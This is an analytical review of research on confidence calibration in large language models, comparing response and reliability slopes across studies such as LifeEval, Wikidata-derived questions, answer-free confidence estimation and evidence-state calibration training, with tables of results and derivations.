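Michael, BenShushan and colleagues built LifeEval for *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. Each question gives a person's sex and an age they have reached. For example, given an American man who has lived to at least 25, the model might guess that he will die at 78 and state 35% confidence that this is within five years of the truth. The permitted error, or radius, is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years, so the researchers can make a question harder by reducing the radius, without changing what the question is about.

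The true probability comes from the US Social Security Administration's life tables. For a guess of k years and a radius of r:

p = Σ Sᵢ qᵢ, summing over ages i from k − r to k + r,

where Sᵢ is the chance that the person lives to age i, and qᵢ is the chance that someone of that sex who reaches age i dies at that age.

Eleven models answered up to 808 questions each. With a radius of 20 years, their confidence averaged 80.5% and the true probability 92.0%. With a radius of one year, the averages were 34.2% and 9.6%. Putting confidence on the vertical axis and true probability on the horizontal axis gives

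β = (80.5 − 34.2) / (92.0 − 9.6) = 46.3 / 82.4 ≈ 0.56.

A line through these two points crosses the diagonal at about 66%. The average model was therefore overconfident on questions harder than that and underconfident on easier ones.

A calibrated model can also have a response slope below 1 if it can't distinguish hard questions from easy ones. That is a weak explanation here, because each question gives the radius, and recognizing that a one-year window is harder to hit than a 20-year window requires no knowledge of mortality.

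### Slopes for individual models

For each model, Michael and colleagues regressed overconfidence on difficulty, where difficulty is 1 minus the highest probability that any guess could achieve. The slope averaged 0.168 for the five models they class as reasoning models and 0.732 for the six they class as chat models.

These coefficients can be converted into response slopes if each model's guesses are about as good as possible, so that its true probability p equals the maximum. Difficulty is then 1 − p. When p falls by 10 points, difficulty rises by 10 points and confidence falls by 10β points, so overconfidence rises by 10(1 − β) points. Hence

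coefficient = 1 − β, or β = 1 − coefficient.

The average response slope is therefore about 0.83 for the reasoning models and 0.27 for the chat models.

The assumption seems reasonable. The true probability of the guesses averaged 54.2% for reasoning models and 52.8% for chat models, compared with 56.8% for the best possible guesses. These averages don't show whether the shortfall was the same on easy and hard questions, but the result isn't very sensitive to this. If p changed by only 0.95 points for each point of change in the maximum, the slopes would be 0.82 and 0.23.

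| Model | Class | Coefficient | Implied response slope | Mean confidence minus mean true probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 0.053 | 0.95 | 3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 0.092 | 0.91 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 0.180 | 0.82 | −1 |
| o3 | Reasoning | 0.189 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 0.192 | 0.81 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 0.327 | 0.67 | −4 |
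| GPT-4o | Chat | 0.604 | 0.40 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 0.782 | 0.22 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Chat | 0.874 | 0.13 | 19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chat | 0.941 | 0.06 | 12 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 0.996 | 0.00 | 27 |

Claude Haiku 3's confidence averaged 80% and had essentially no relationship with difficulty. GPT-4o was only 5 points overconfident (last column), but its confidence fell by just 4 points for every 10-point fall in the true probability. The slopes don't fully separate reasoning models from chat models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a chat model, had about the same slope as o3, and without it the chat average would be 0.16.

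The correlation between confidence and true probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. The reliability slope equals the squared correlation divided by the response slope, so it would be about 0.94² / 0.83 = 1.06 for the reasoning models, close to the ideal of 1. It would be about 0.85 for the chat models, though this estimate is very rough because it uses averages over such different models. If the chat models' confidence had only been squeezed into too narrow a range, their reliability slope would have been far above 1. Much of their problem must therefore be that their confidence was only loosely related to the true probability, which fits the noise explanation of the hard-easy effect that Michael and colleagues favour.

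Michael and colleagues warned that LifeEval is an unusual task and may not represent others. They also worried that models had seen the life tables in training. They had Claude Sonnet 4 look for signs of this in the models' written reasoning, and it found strong evidence in 22% of responses, including 71% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 72% of DeepSeek-R1's. On the responses with no such evidence, the average coefficients were similar, at 0.197 and 0.728. But only 35 to 45 such responses remained for each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and o3, and o3's implied slope fell from 0.81 to 0.59. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is a more convincing case, because its slope was still 0.82 on the 692 responses that showed no sign of the tables.

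### Accuracy plotted against confidence

In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) fitted the reliability slope, with correctness on the vertical axis and stated confidence on the horizontal. They wanted questions that models were unlikely to have seen in training, so they generated 10,000 yes-or-no questions by applying logical rules to facts from Wikidata, a public database. For example, from "Haruki Murakami is located in Kyoto" and "Kyoto is located in Japan", a program infers that Murakami is located in Japan. Other rules negate a fact, reverse it or combine several steps. The models answered, explained their reasoning, and then stated the probability that their answer was correct.

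The last row of the table is for 545 people recruited online, who answered ten questions each from a subset of 2,000.

| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Standard deviation of confidence | Reliability slope | Fitted accuracy at 100% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 94% | 4.5 points | 1.36 | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 94% | 5.3 | 2.57 | 80% |
| o1 | 73% | 95% | 4.4 | 2.77 | 86% |
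| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 86% | 10.2 | 1.46 | 83% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 94% | 7.5 | 0.67 | 65% |
| People | 66% | 70% | 20.3 | 0.52 | 81% |

When GPT-4o's or o1's confidence fell by 10 points, accuracy fell by more than 25 points. Their confidence is under-sensitive on this axis because it changes much less than their accuracy. When people's confidence fell by 10 points, their accuracy fell by about 5 points, so their confidence is over-sensitive on the same axis. People were overconfident when they felt sure and slightly underconfident when they thought they were guessing, with 54% of their answers at 50% confidence being right.

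The human slope doesn't prove that people overreact to difficulty, because random error in their confidence or differences in how individuals use the scale would also pull the slope below 1. Neither can explain GPT-4o's slope of 2.57.

Such a steep slope is a practical problem for users. Model answers with a confidence of 90% or less were right about half the time, compared with nearly 80% for answers with higher confidence. Sun and colleagues showed a second group of people the models' answers and let them revise their own. When people saw an answer with a confidence between 80% and 90%, their accuracy didn't improve, but their overconfidence rose by about 16 points.

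GPT-3.5's accuracy of 35% is well below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests a bias towards one answer or faulty questions. The researchers checked by hand that the 2,000 questions people answered were unambiguous, so those questions are more trustworthy. On them, GPT-4o's slope was 2.65 and o1's was 2.61, so bad questions probably don't explain the steep slopes.

The slopes depend on how the evaluator computes confidence. Sun and colleagues also asked for the probability that the facts behind the answer were correct and the probability that the reasoning was correct, and multiplied the two. This lowered GPT-4o's slope to 1.54 and o1's to 1.64. If both probabilities fall from 95% to 90%, their product falls from 90% to 81%, so multiplying makes confidence change by about 9 points instead of 5. Llama 3.1's slope became 0.90, close to the ideal, but the model was still overconfident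 by 16 points on average.

### Is a steep slope a Dunning-Kruger effect?

Sun and colleagues interpret the models' steep slopes as a strong Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overestimate themselves because they don't know what they lack. They suggest that a person who sees the name of a Roman emperor may realise they know little Roman history, whereas a language model cannot detect what its training data left out. They conclude that the effect is stronger in the more advanced models, whose slopes are steeper.

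The Dunning-Kruger effect is usually measured by comparing performers with each other, rather than one performer's results on easier and harder questions. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) compares six models this way on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. The weaker models were overconfident, and the stronger ones were better calibrated or underconfident. Sun and colleagues' data show the same pattern, with GPT-3.5 overestimating its accuracy by 59 points and o1 by 22. By this standard, the effect is weakest in o1, the model with the steepest slope.

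A steep slope is also compatible with excellent self-knowledge. The invented model whose confidence is 60% in every right answer and 50% in every wrong one has a slope of 10. On Sun and colleagues' reading, that would be an extreme Dunning-Kruger effect, even though the model's confidence identifies every mistake. On the 2,000 shared questions, confidence accounted for 9% of the variance in correctness for GPT-4o and 5% for people. GPT-4o's confidence was therefore at least as informative as people's, but it varied over a much narrower range.

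Sun and colleagues' data indicate that these models' confidence stays near the top of the scale and falls too little when they are likely to be wrong. Models may well lack a sense of what they don't know, but the slope isn't evidence for that explanation, and Sun and colleagues didn't test it separately.

### Asking for confidence apart from the answer

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tried to make confidence respond more to difficulty by changing how they asked for it. In their method, answer-free confidence estimation, the model reads ten questions and estimates how many it can answer correctly. It gives its answers in response to a separate prompt. They tested Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o on physics, chemistry and biology questions at three levels. The high-school and college questions came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice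 exam questions in 57 subjects, and the expert questions from GPQA.

Xu and colleagues report that the method gave GPT-4o a "steeper" slope and count this as an improvement, whereas Sun and colleagues count a steeper slope as a fault. The two papers agree once the axes are clear. Xu and colleagues describe "flat confidence curves regardless of accuracy" and treat a lower line as a sign of less overconfidence. This makes sense only if confidence is on the vertical axis, so their slope is a response slope.

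The model's accuracy fell by 20 points from short to long problems, but its confidence fell by only 10. Its slope is therefore 2 on Sun and colleagues' axes and 0.5 on Xu and colleagues' axes. If a better prompt made its confidence fall by 20 points too, both slopes would become 1, so the first line would get flatter and the second steeper. A reader who compared only the words "flatter" and "steeper" would think that one paper had found an improvement and the other a deterioration.

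Xu and colleagues chart their regression lines without stating the slopes, but their table of accuracy and ECE allows a rough check, because mean confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE. With the answer-free method, GPT-4o had an accuracy of 95.0% and an ECE of 3.6 points on college biology, so its mean confidence was at least 91.4%. On expert chemistry, its accuracy was 37.8% and its ECE was 16.1 points, so its mean confidence was at most 53.9%. Confidence fell by at least 37.5 points while accuracy fell by 57.2, so the response slope between the two subjects was at least 0.66.

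With the standard prompt, which asks for an answer and a confidence together, GPT-4o's accuracy on the same two sets was 95.7% and 35.0%, and its ECE was 4.0 and 48.5 points. If it was overconfident at every confidence level on expert chemistry, which is likely with such low accuracy, its mean confidence there was 83.5% and the slope is at most 0.27. The answer-free method therefore made GPT-4o's confidence much more responsive to difficulty. For Llama and Claude, the same calculation shows only that the slope with the answer-free method is at least about 0.3, and Xu and colleagues describe these models' confidence as relatively flat.

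GPT-4o's average ECE was 23.2 points with the standard prompt and 13.2 with the answer-free method, a cut of 43%. Their headline figure is 58%, but recomputing the averages from the nine subject-and-level results shows that the table swaps GPT-4o's averages with Claude's.

A smaller experiment does report GPT-4o's mean confidence. It used 100 factual questions from Natural Questions and 100 from the much harder SimpleQA.

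| Method | Accuracy and confidence, Natural Questions | Accuracy and confidence, SimpleQA | Response slope between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence together | 74%, 77% | 31%, 87% | −0.23 |
| Answer ten questions, then estimate the score | 74%, 78% | 36%, 78% | 0 |
| Answer-free | 74%, 75% | 36%, 25% | 1.32 |

With the standard prompt, confidence was higher on the harder set. With the answer-free method, confidence fell by 50 points while accuracy fell by 38, a slope of 1.32, which is an overreaction. Two sets of 100 questions are too few to make this slope reliable, and the questions test recall more than reasoning, but the contrast between the methods is large.

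The answer-free method made calibration worse on some easy questions. On college biology, for example, Llama's ECE rose from 1.4 to 17.1 points. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the method may cause underconfidence on easy tasks. The estimate also covers ten questions at once, so a user can't tell from it which answers to check.

Asking a model for its confidence before it attempts a task does not always help either. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro estimated its chance of success on tasks that took up to about 15 minutes to carry out. Its estimates averaged 99% before it started and 77% after it finished, but it succeeded on only 22% of the tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models for a probability of success before they attempted each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, and every model was overconfident.

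*Blind Spots* (2026) comes closer to measuring a slope, because it compares advance predictions on an easier and a harder set of command-line tasks. All the models lowered their predictions on the harder set, but by less than their success rates fell. Overconfidence rose from 13 to 15 points for GLM-5.2 and from 38 to 41 points for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, so most of it was already present on the easier tasks. The increases show mild under-sensitivity. If the success rate had fallen by 20 points, for example, a rise of 2 or 3 points in overconfidence would mean a response slope of 0.90 or 0.85.

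### Does confidence follow difficulty at all?

Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, tested whether one model's confidence indicates how hard a problem is for a group of other models. They defined difficulty as the share of that group that got the problem wrong, and used 500 problems from each of two sets of competition mathematics, HARP and E2H-AMC.

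The best confidence signal tested was the number of disagreements among a model's answers to seven rewordings of the same problem, out of 21 possible pairs. The rewordings included changing the order of the premises and translating the problem into Chinese. For example, Qwen3-8B solved a problem about a complex number that 75% of the reference models got wrong. But on the seven rewordings, it gave the right answer twice, the same wrong answer three times and no usable answer twice. Only four of the 21 pairs matched, which showed that the problem was difficult for the model even though it had answered the original version correctly.

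The table gives each signal's average rank correlation with difficulty, where 1 would mean that the signal ranks the problems exactly in order of difficulty.

| Signal | HARP | E2H-AMC |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between answers to reworded problems | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Spread of repeated answers to the same problem | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Length of the solution | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| The model's own rating of difficulty | 0.47 | 0.39 |
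| Stated confidence as a number (reversed) | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Stated confidence as a phrase (reversed) | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Token-level uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.26 |

Sampled confidence followed difficulty better than stated confidence did, although Bao and colleagues caution that they couldn't compute every signal for the same models. The difficulty measure is also imperfect, since on HARP the problem rankings from two halves of the reference group had a correlation of only 0.52. Even a perfect confidence signal would therefore have scored well below 1.

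A signal can have a perfect rank correlation and still have a response slope close to zero. Bao and colleagues' results therefore show which signals contain information about difficulty, but not whether those signals change enough as questions get harder.

Models may also miss difficulty that isn't obvious from the question. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, had 38 models rate the difficulty of sixty graduate economics problems from 1 to 10 without solving them. The correlation between rating and accuracy was only −0.185. Accuracy was about 67% on each of the two easiest-rated quarters, 59% on the third and 38% on the hardest, so the ratings identified the hardest problems but were otherwise of little use.

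Akimitsu then made the problems harder by adding an irrelevant passage. Accuracy fell by about 12 points, but the average rating moved 0.18 points towards "easier" on the ten-point scale. Although that shift could be chance (p = 0.07), the 95% interval allows a shift towards "harder" of at most about 0.02 points, so on average the models' ratings did not reflect the added difficulty. In LifeEval, where the radius is written in the question, the reasoning models responded to most of the change in difficulty.

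*Confidence Comes from Experience* compared only attempts at equally difficult questions and found that stated confidence still separated right from wrong attempts, with an AUROC of 0.74 averaged over nine benchmarks and four models. A model's stated confidence can therefore give useful information about a particular attempt even if it changes too little as questions get harder.

### The results side by side

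GPT-4o appears in three of the studies. Its response slope was about 0.40 on LifeEval and at most 0.27 between Xu and colleagues' easiest and hardest subjects with the standard prompt. Sun and colleagues instead measured a reliability slope of 2.57. The product of the two slopes can't exceed 1, so the response slope was at most 0.39. This rule can fail when a model's answers vary, but GPT-4o's answers hardly changed when Sun and colleagues repeated the test. On these three very different kinds of question, GPT-4o's stated confidence changed by at most about four-tenths as much as its chance of success.

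In the table, "under-sensitive" and "over-sensitive" refer to the slope named in the same row.

| Study | Vertical axis | Horizontal axis | Result | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, all eleven models | Confidence | True probability | Response slope 0.56 | Under-sensitive |
| Michael and colleagues, by class of model | Overconfidence | Difficulty | Implied response slope 0.83 (reasoning), 0.27 (chat) | Under-sensitive, chat models far more so |
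| Sun and colleagues, GPT-4o and o1 | Correctness | Confidence | Reliability slope 2.57 and 2.77 | Under-sensitive |
| Sun and colleagues, people | Correctness | Confidence | Reliability slope 0.52 | Over-sensitive, possibly from random error |
| Xu and colleagues, GPT-4o, standard prompt | Confidence | Accuracy | Response slope at most 0.27 | Under-sensitive |
| Xu and colleagues, GPT-4o, answer-free | Confidence | Accuracy | Response slope at least 0.66 | Much more responsive |
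| *Blind Spots* | Predicted success | Actual success | Overconfidence 2 to 3 points higher on harder tasks | Response slope below 1, size unknown |
| Bao and colleagues, stated confidence as a number | None (rank correlation) | None | 0.29 to 0.39 with difficulty for other models | Some information about difficulty, no slope |
| Akimitsu | None (correlation) | None | −0.185 between rated difficulty and accuracy | Little information about difficulty, no slope |

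## Results on grade-school maths, logic, commonsense and multi-step questions

Studies of ordinary reasoning benchmarks rarely report a slope. Most report an ECE, an AUROC or a Brier score, none of which determines the slope. Some also give enough other figures to calculate how far confidence moved.

### Arithmetic

Yang and colleagues tested three open models on GSM8K and estimated each question's success rate from 100 answers. They compared stated confidence and P(True), both collected before the model answered, with a probe. The probe is a small linear model trained to predict the success rate from the network's activations at the last token of the question, averaged across layers. It takes less compute than generating one token. The table gives Brier scores against the success rates.

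| Method | Olmo-3-7B | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers from 0 to 1 | 0.3119 | 0.3144 | 0.3195 |
| Stated confidence | 0.0444 | 0.0455 | 0.0247 |
| P(True) | 0.1266 | 0.0483 | 0.0299 |
| Probe | 0.0364 | 0.0377 | 0.0291 |

These scores look excellent next to random numbers, but low scores come easily when a model gets nearly everything right. If μᵢ is the success rate on question i, random numbers score 1/3 minus the mean of μᵢ(1 − μᵢ). For gpt-oss-20b, that mean must be 0.3333 − 0.3195 = 0.0138. The model's average success rate is about 96%, so a constant confidence of 96% would score

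Var(μ) = 0.96 × 0.04 − 0.0138 = 0.0246.

The model's stated confidence scored 0.0247. A constant 96% would score 0.029 if the average success rate were 95.5% and 0.020 if it were 96.5%, so the comparison is sensitive to rounding. Still, none of the three methods clearly beats that constant, and even a constant 100% would score about 0.026.

The slope behind such a score could be almost anything. Measured against success rates,

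Brier = Var(μ) + Var(c) × (1 − 2b) + (c̄ − μ̄)².

A score equal to Var(μ) can result from confidence that hardly varies, whatever its slope. It can also result from a slope of 0.5 with no overall bias, or from a slope of 1 with confidence that is too high on average by one standard deviation of μ.

Forecasts of the success rate are more useful on harder problems. On MATH-500, Yang and colleagues used them to predict the chance of getting at least one correct answer in k attempts, which is 1 − (1 − μ)ᵏ, where μ is the success rate. A model with a success rate of 0.6 has a 97% chance in four attempts, but a prediction based on one marked answer would be either 0% or 100%. For Qwen3-8B with 16 attempts, the mean squared error was 0.125 for predictions based on one marked answer and 0.027 for those based on the probe.

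### Arithmetic with typing errors

Typing errors make GSM8K harder without affecting the arithmetic. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DisCal*, altered one character in 30% of the words and left the numbers unchanged, so that "James decides" might become "Jams dcides". The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, fell from 85.7% to 59.1%, and its ECE rose from 0.097 to 0.358. Confidence was the geometric mean of the answer tokens' probabilities.

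These figures allow a rough estimate of the response slope. If the model was overconfident at every level of confidence, its mean confidence was its accuracy plus its ECE, which is 95.4% on the clean problems and 94.9% on the noisy ones. Then

β = (95.4 − 94.9) / (85.7 − 59.1) = 0.5 / 26.6 ≈ 0.02.

The typing errors had almost no effect on confidence. This is expected of answer-token probability, which stays high when a model misreads the question and then calculates correctly.

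Confidence based on several samples did better. The table gives ECE and AUROC on the noisy problems for four reasoning models.

| Confidence | Skywork-7B | GLM-Z1-9B | DeepSeek-7B | DeepSeek-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | 0.34, 0.60 | 0.23, 0.52 | 0.36, 0.58 | 0.27, 0.59 |
| Stated after the model criticises its own answer | 0.29, 0.65 | 0.16, 0.72 | 0.32, 0.61 | 0.28, 0.67 |
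| Agreement among five answers | 0.15, 0.79 | 0.13, 0.72 | 0.14, 0.81 | 0.15, 0.78 |

Agreement may have done better partly because Zhang and colleagues marked the majority answer for this method, and majority answers tend to be right more often than single ones. But as the share of altered words rose from 10% to 30%, the average entropy of the five answers rose from 0.24 to 0.42. Sampled confidence therefore fell as noise increased, as it should, though these figures don't show whether it fell enough.

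The damage also depended heavily on the kind of error. The ECE of the answer-token probability was 0.15 when neighbouring letters were swapped and 0.18 when letters were deleted, but 0.49 when characters were inserted and 0.56 when they were substituted. Substitution can put digits inside words, as in "s9rint", which people rarely type and which a model could mistake for a quantity. Ordinary typos are probably less harmful than the overall figures indicate.

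In one example with real typos, a problem asks what percentage more likely someone is to roll a number above 3 on a die than to roll two even numbers in a row. The model answered 25% three times and 100% twice, with an answer-token probability of 0.9995. Zhang and colleagues attribute the split to the typos, but the question is ambiguous even without them. The chances are 50% and 25%, so the first is 25 percentage points higher, or 100% higher in relative terms. Either way, a confidence of 0.9995 was far too high for a model that reached the expected answer only three times in five.

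The numbers a model calculates along the way may not give a better signal than its final answer. *From Meta-Thought to Execution* (2026) bases confidence on the least certain of these numbers, defining it as e⁻ᴴ, where H is the entropy at that number. After standard training on worked solutions followed by reinforcement learning, Llama 3.1 8B had a confidence above 0.5 on 24% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. The paper's own training method reversed this pattern, with shares of 15% and 32%, respectively.

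### Logic

On logic puzzles, the timing of the request for confidence has a large effect, which varies by model. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 how likely they were to solve a problem, telling them not to solve it yet, and then had them solve it and asked how likely their answer was to be correct. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that the position of the request determines what information the confidence can draw on, and here only the later estimate can draw on the solution.

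The logic questions were 400 puzzles from RiddleBench, which involve deduction, spatial reasoning and satisfying several constraints at once. Kale also used 500 problems from Mathematics Stack Exchange and 750 trivia questions.

| Model and task | ECE before solving | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| GPT-5.4, maths | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
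| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, maths | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |

Both confidences refer to the same answers, so accuracy is the same before and after. If a model was overconfident throughout, the change in its ECE equals the change in its mean confidence. On that assumption, GPT-5.4's mean confidence on the puzzles fell by about 20 points after it solved them, and Claude's rose by about 13. Kale suggests that writing out a long chain of reasoning can create false certainty.

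The 95% intervals for Claude's ECE before (0.29 to 0.39) and after (0.42 to 0.53) do not overlap. Its AUROC intervals overlap, so the drop from 0.767 to 0.695 is less certain. Kale repeated the experiment with the puzzles translated into Marathi, and the ECE again rose, from about 0.33 to 0.51. Although the puzzles were the same, the second rise makes it unlikely that the first was a fluke of one run.

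A bigger worry is that Kale limited every reply to 450 tokens, or a few hundred words. A puzzle with several constraints can easily take more than that, so the limit may have cut off some solutions before they reached an answer. In those cases, a model that predicted success might have been able to solve the puzzle if given more room. Some of the measured overconfidence could therefore come from the limit, especially in predictions made before solving, when nothing indicated to the model that its reply would end early.

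Kale doesn't report accuracy and mean confidence by task, and the slope can't be calculated from ECE and AUROC alone. Suppose a model solves 28% of the puzzles in one half of a set and 48% in the other half. The table shows two ways it might state its confidence.

| Confidence on the two halves | ECE | AUROC | Reliability slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% and 95% | 0.47 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 84% and 86% | 0.47 | 0.61 | 10 |

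In the first row, subtracting 47 points from every confidence would make the confidences perfectly calibrated. In the second, their range would also have to be ten times as wide. Claude's ECE of 0.472 is compatible with either case. Its AUROC of 0.500 for confidence on maths questions before solving them is more informative, because a confidence that ranks right and wrong answers no better than chance will usually have a slope near zero.

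Kale also sorted 200 wrong answers from all the tasks by type of error. Confidence was highest for answers with invented facts or misused theorems, averaging 84% before solving and 76% after. It was lowest for answers that failed purely through bad reasoning, so the models' confidence seems to have partly reflected how difficult the reasoning would be.

Older models' stated confidence was even less informative. Pawitan and Holmes (2024), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo 250 questions on formal fallacies, in which the model must judge whether an argument is logically valid. Both models stated a confidence of 100 on every question but got only 62% to 70% right. The reliability slope is undefined for such data, and the response slope is 0.

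On 187 questions about cause and effect, GPT-4o did vary its confidence, and it was right 80% of the time when it stated a confidence of 95 or more and 60% of the time when it stated less. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy was about the same in both confidence groups. Pawitan and Holmes also asked the models for fair betting odds on these answers. GPT-4o offered even odds, which imply a 50% chance of being right, on 55% of the questions, so its confidence depended heavily on whether they asked for a score or a bet.

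Training a separate model to estimate confidence has not solved the problem for long solutions. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* tested such estimators on the answers of six open models to six benchmarks, including BIG-Bench Hard, the collection that contains the fallacy questions. One method had the best average AUROC, 0.672, and another had the best average ECE, 0.148. These averages combine logic with law, medicine, finance and maths, so they aren't results for logic alone.

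### Commonsense

Early work on commonsense questions found that explanations could make a model more accurate but less well calibrated. In *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave LLaMA-30B, an early open model from Meta, worked examples with an explanation before each answer. The model then explained its own answers in the same way. They measured its confidence as the probability of the answer token.

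| Worked examples in the prompt | CommonsenseQA accuracy | CommonsenseQA ECE | StrategyQA accuracy | StrategyQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.6% | 0.048 | 45.0% | 0.204 |
| 1 | 58.9% | 0.232 | 61.9% | 0.154 |
| 4 | 64.4% | 0.283 | 67.2% | 0.161 |
| 8 | 65.3% | 0.289 | 66.5% | 0.152 |

On CommonsenseQA, mean confidence without examples was at most 35.6 + 4.8 = 40.4%. With four examples, it was about 64.4 + 28.3 = 92.7% if the model was overconfident at every level. On that assumption, confidence rose by at least 52 points while accuracy rose by 29. This shows that confidence can rise too much in response to something that helps the model, although it isn't a response slope in the usual sense because the prompt changed and the questions did not.

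Zhang and colleagues attribute the worse calibration to the long explanation before the answer. That fits how answer-token probability works. But the prompt without examples also lacked explanations, so the comparison can't separate their effects. StrategyQA also doesn't follow the pattern, because its ECE was highest without examples, when the model did worse than chance on yes-or-no questions.

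More recent studies have found similar effects from longer reasoning on other kinds of question. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports that giving small models more room to reason can raise confidence more than accuracy on questions designed to trap them, but claims this only for those models. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, asked models to judge how confident experts are in statements about climate and health. Longer reasoning made the models more overconfident, whereas letting them search for evidence raised accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3%. The task depends on knowing what experts wrote, which reasoning could not supply. CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA also depend partly on stored knowledge, so reasoning may have the same limit there.

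### Multi-step questions with changing evidence

Multi-step questions allow a more direct test of sensitivity, because a researcher can supply or withhold the fact for each step. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) did this in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* with three-step questions from MuSiQue. One question is who the first convert to the most common religion in Southeast Asia appointed as arbitrator. The three facts needed, each in a separate paragraph, are that the religion is Islam, that Ali was the first convert, and that Ali appointed Abu Musa Ashaari.

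The researchers made several versions of each question. One has no paragraphs, and every other version has exactly three, so a model can't judge its chances from the length of the text. None, one, two or all three of these paragraphs are useful, and the rest are related but useless. Only the evidence changes between versions, unlike in the lifespan test in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, which changed how precise an answer had to be.

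Li and colleagues call their requirement evidence-state calibration, where an evidence state is a question together with the evidence the model has at that point. Confidence must be calibrated in the usual sense. It must also change as much as the success probability whenever the evidence changes. For any two versions s and t of a question,

c(t) − c(s) ≈ p(t) − p(s).

If this holds exactly, the response slope within each question is 1 and every point lies on the line. This is stricter than requiring only a slope of 1, which would still allow random errors around the line.

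Ordinary calibration does not guarantee this, as a split of the squared error shows. Let c̄ᵢ and p̄ᵢ be the average confidence and success probability over the mᵢ versions of question i, and let δₛₜ be the change in confidence from version s to version t minus the change in success probability. Then

mean of (c − p)² = mean of (c̄ᵢ − p̄ᵢ)² + mean of [ (1 / 2mᵢ²) Σ δₛₜ² ],

where the sum covers all ordered pairs of versions. The first term is the between-question part, which measures whether confidence is right for each question on average. The other is the within-question part, which measures whether confidence follows the evidence.

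Suppose a question has two versions, one that the model solves 10% of the time and one that it solves 90% of the time.

| Confidence on the two versions | Between-question part | Within-question part | Total | Response slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 30% and 70% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| 0% and 80% | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 1 |

The confidence in the first row is perfectly calibrated, since answers given 50% confidence are right half the time, but it is useless for deciding whether to look for more evidence. The confidence in the last row is miscalibrated, at 10 points too low in both versions, but it has by far the smallest error.

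### Training confidence to follow the evidence

Li and colleagues' training method, SuffiCE, starts by sampling ten answers to each version of a question and recording the share that is correct. A copy of the model then sees the question and the evidence and must reply with one letter, A to answer now or S to seek more information. The confidence comes from the probabilities of those two letters:

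c = P(A) / (P(A) + P(S)).

Training adjusts a small set of added weights in the copy to reduce the loss

L = −p̂ ln c − (1 − p̂) ln(1 − c),

where p̂ is the observed success rate. If three of ten answers are correct, the loss is 0.95 at a confidence of 0.7 and reaches its minimum of 0.61 at a confidence of 0.3. Ten samples give only a rough success rate, but the loss is linear in p̂, so the errors average out over many examples and the best confidence is still the true success probability.

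The training set had 1,500 versions of 200 MuSiQue questions, and the test set had 600 versions of 80 others. The models were Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and three Qwen models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. In the table, "before" is the same A-or-S confidence without training. The change correlation is the correlation between changes in confidence and changes in success across versions of the same question. The change error is the average absolute difference between the two changes.

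| Model | Mean success | Brier before, after | AUROC before, after | Change correlation before, after | Change error before, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 43% | 0.184, 0.134 | 0.75, 0.79 | 0.43, 0.63 | 0.36, 0.29 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31% | 0.182, 0.092 | 0.74, 0.83 | 0.27, 0.72 | 0.35, 0.24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25% | 0.197, 0.078 | 0.75, 0.83 | 0.36, 0.67 | 0.38, 0.24 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 25% | 0.122, 0.086 | 0.78, 0.82 | 0.34, 0.61 | 0.31, 0.26 |

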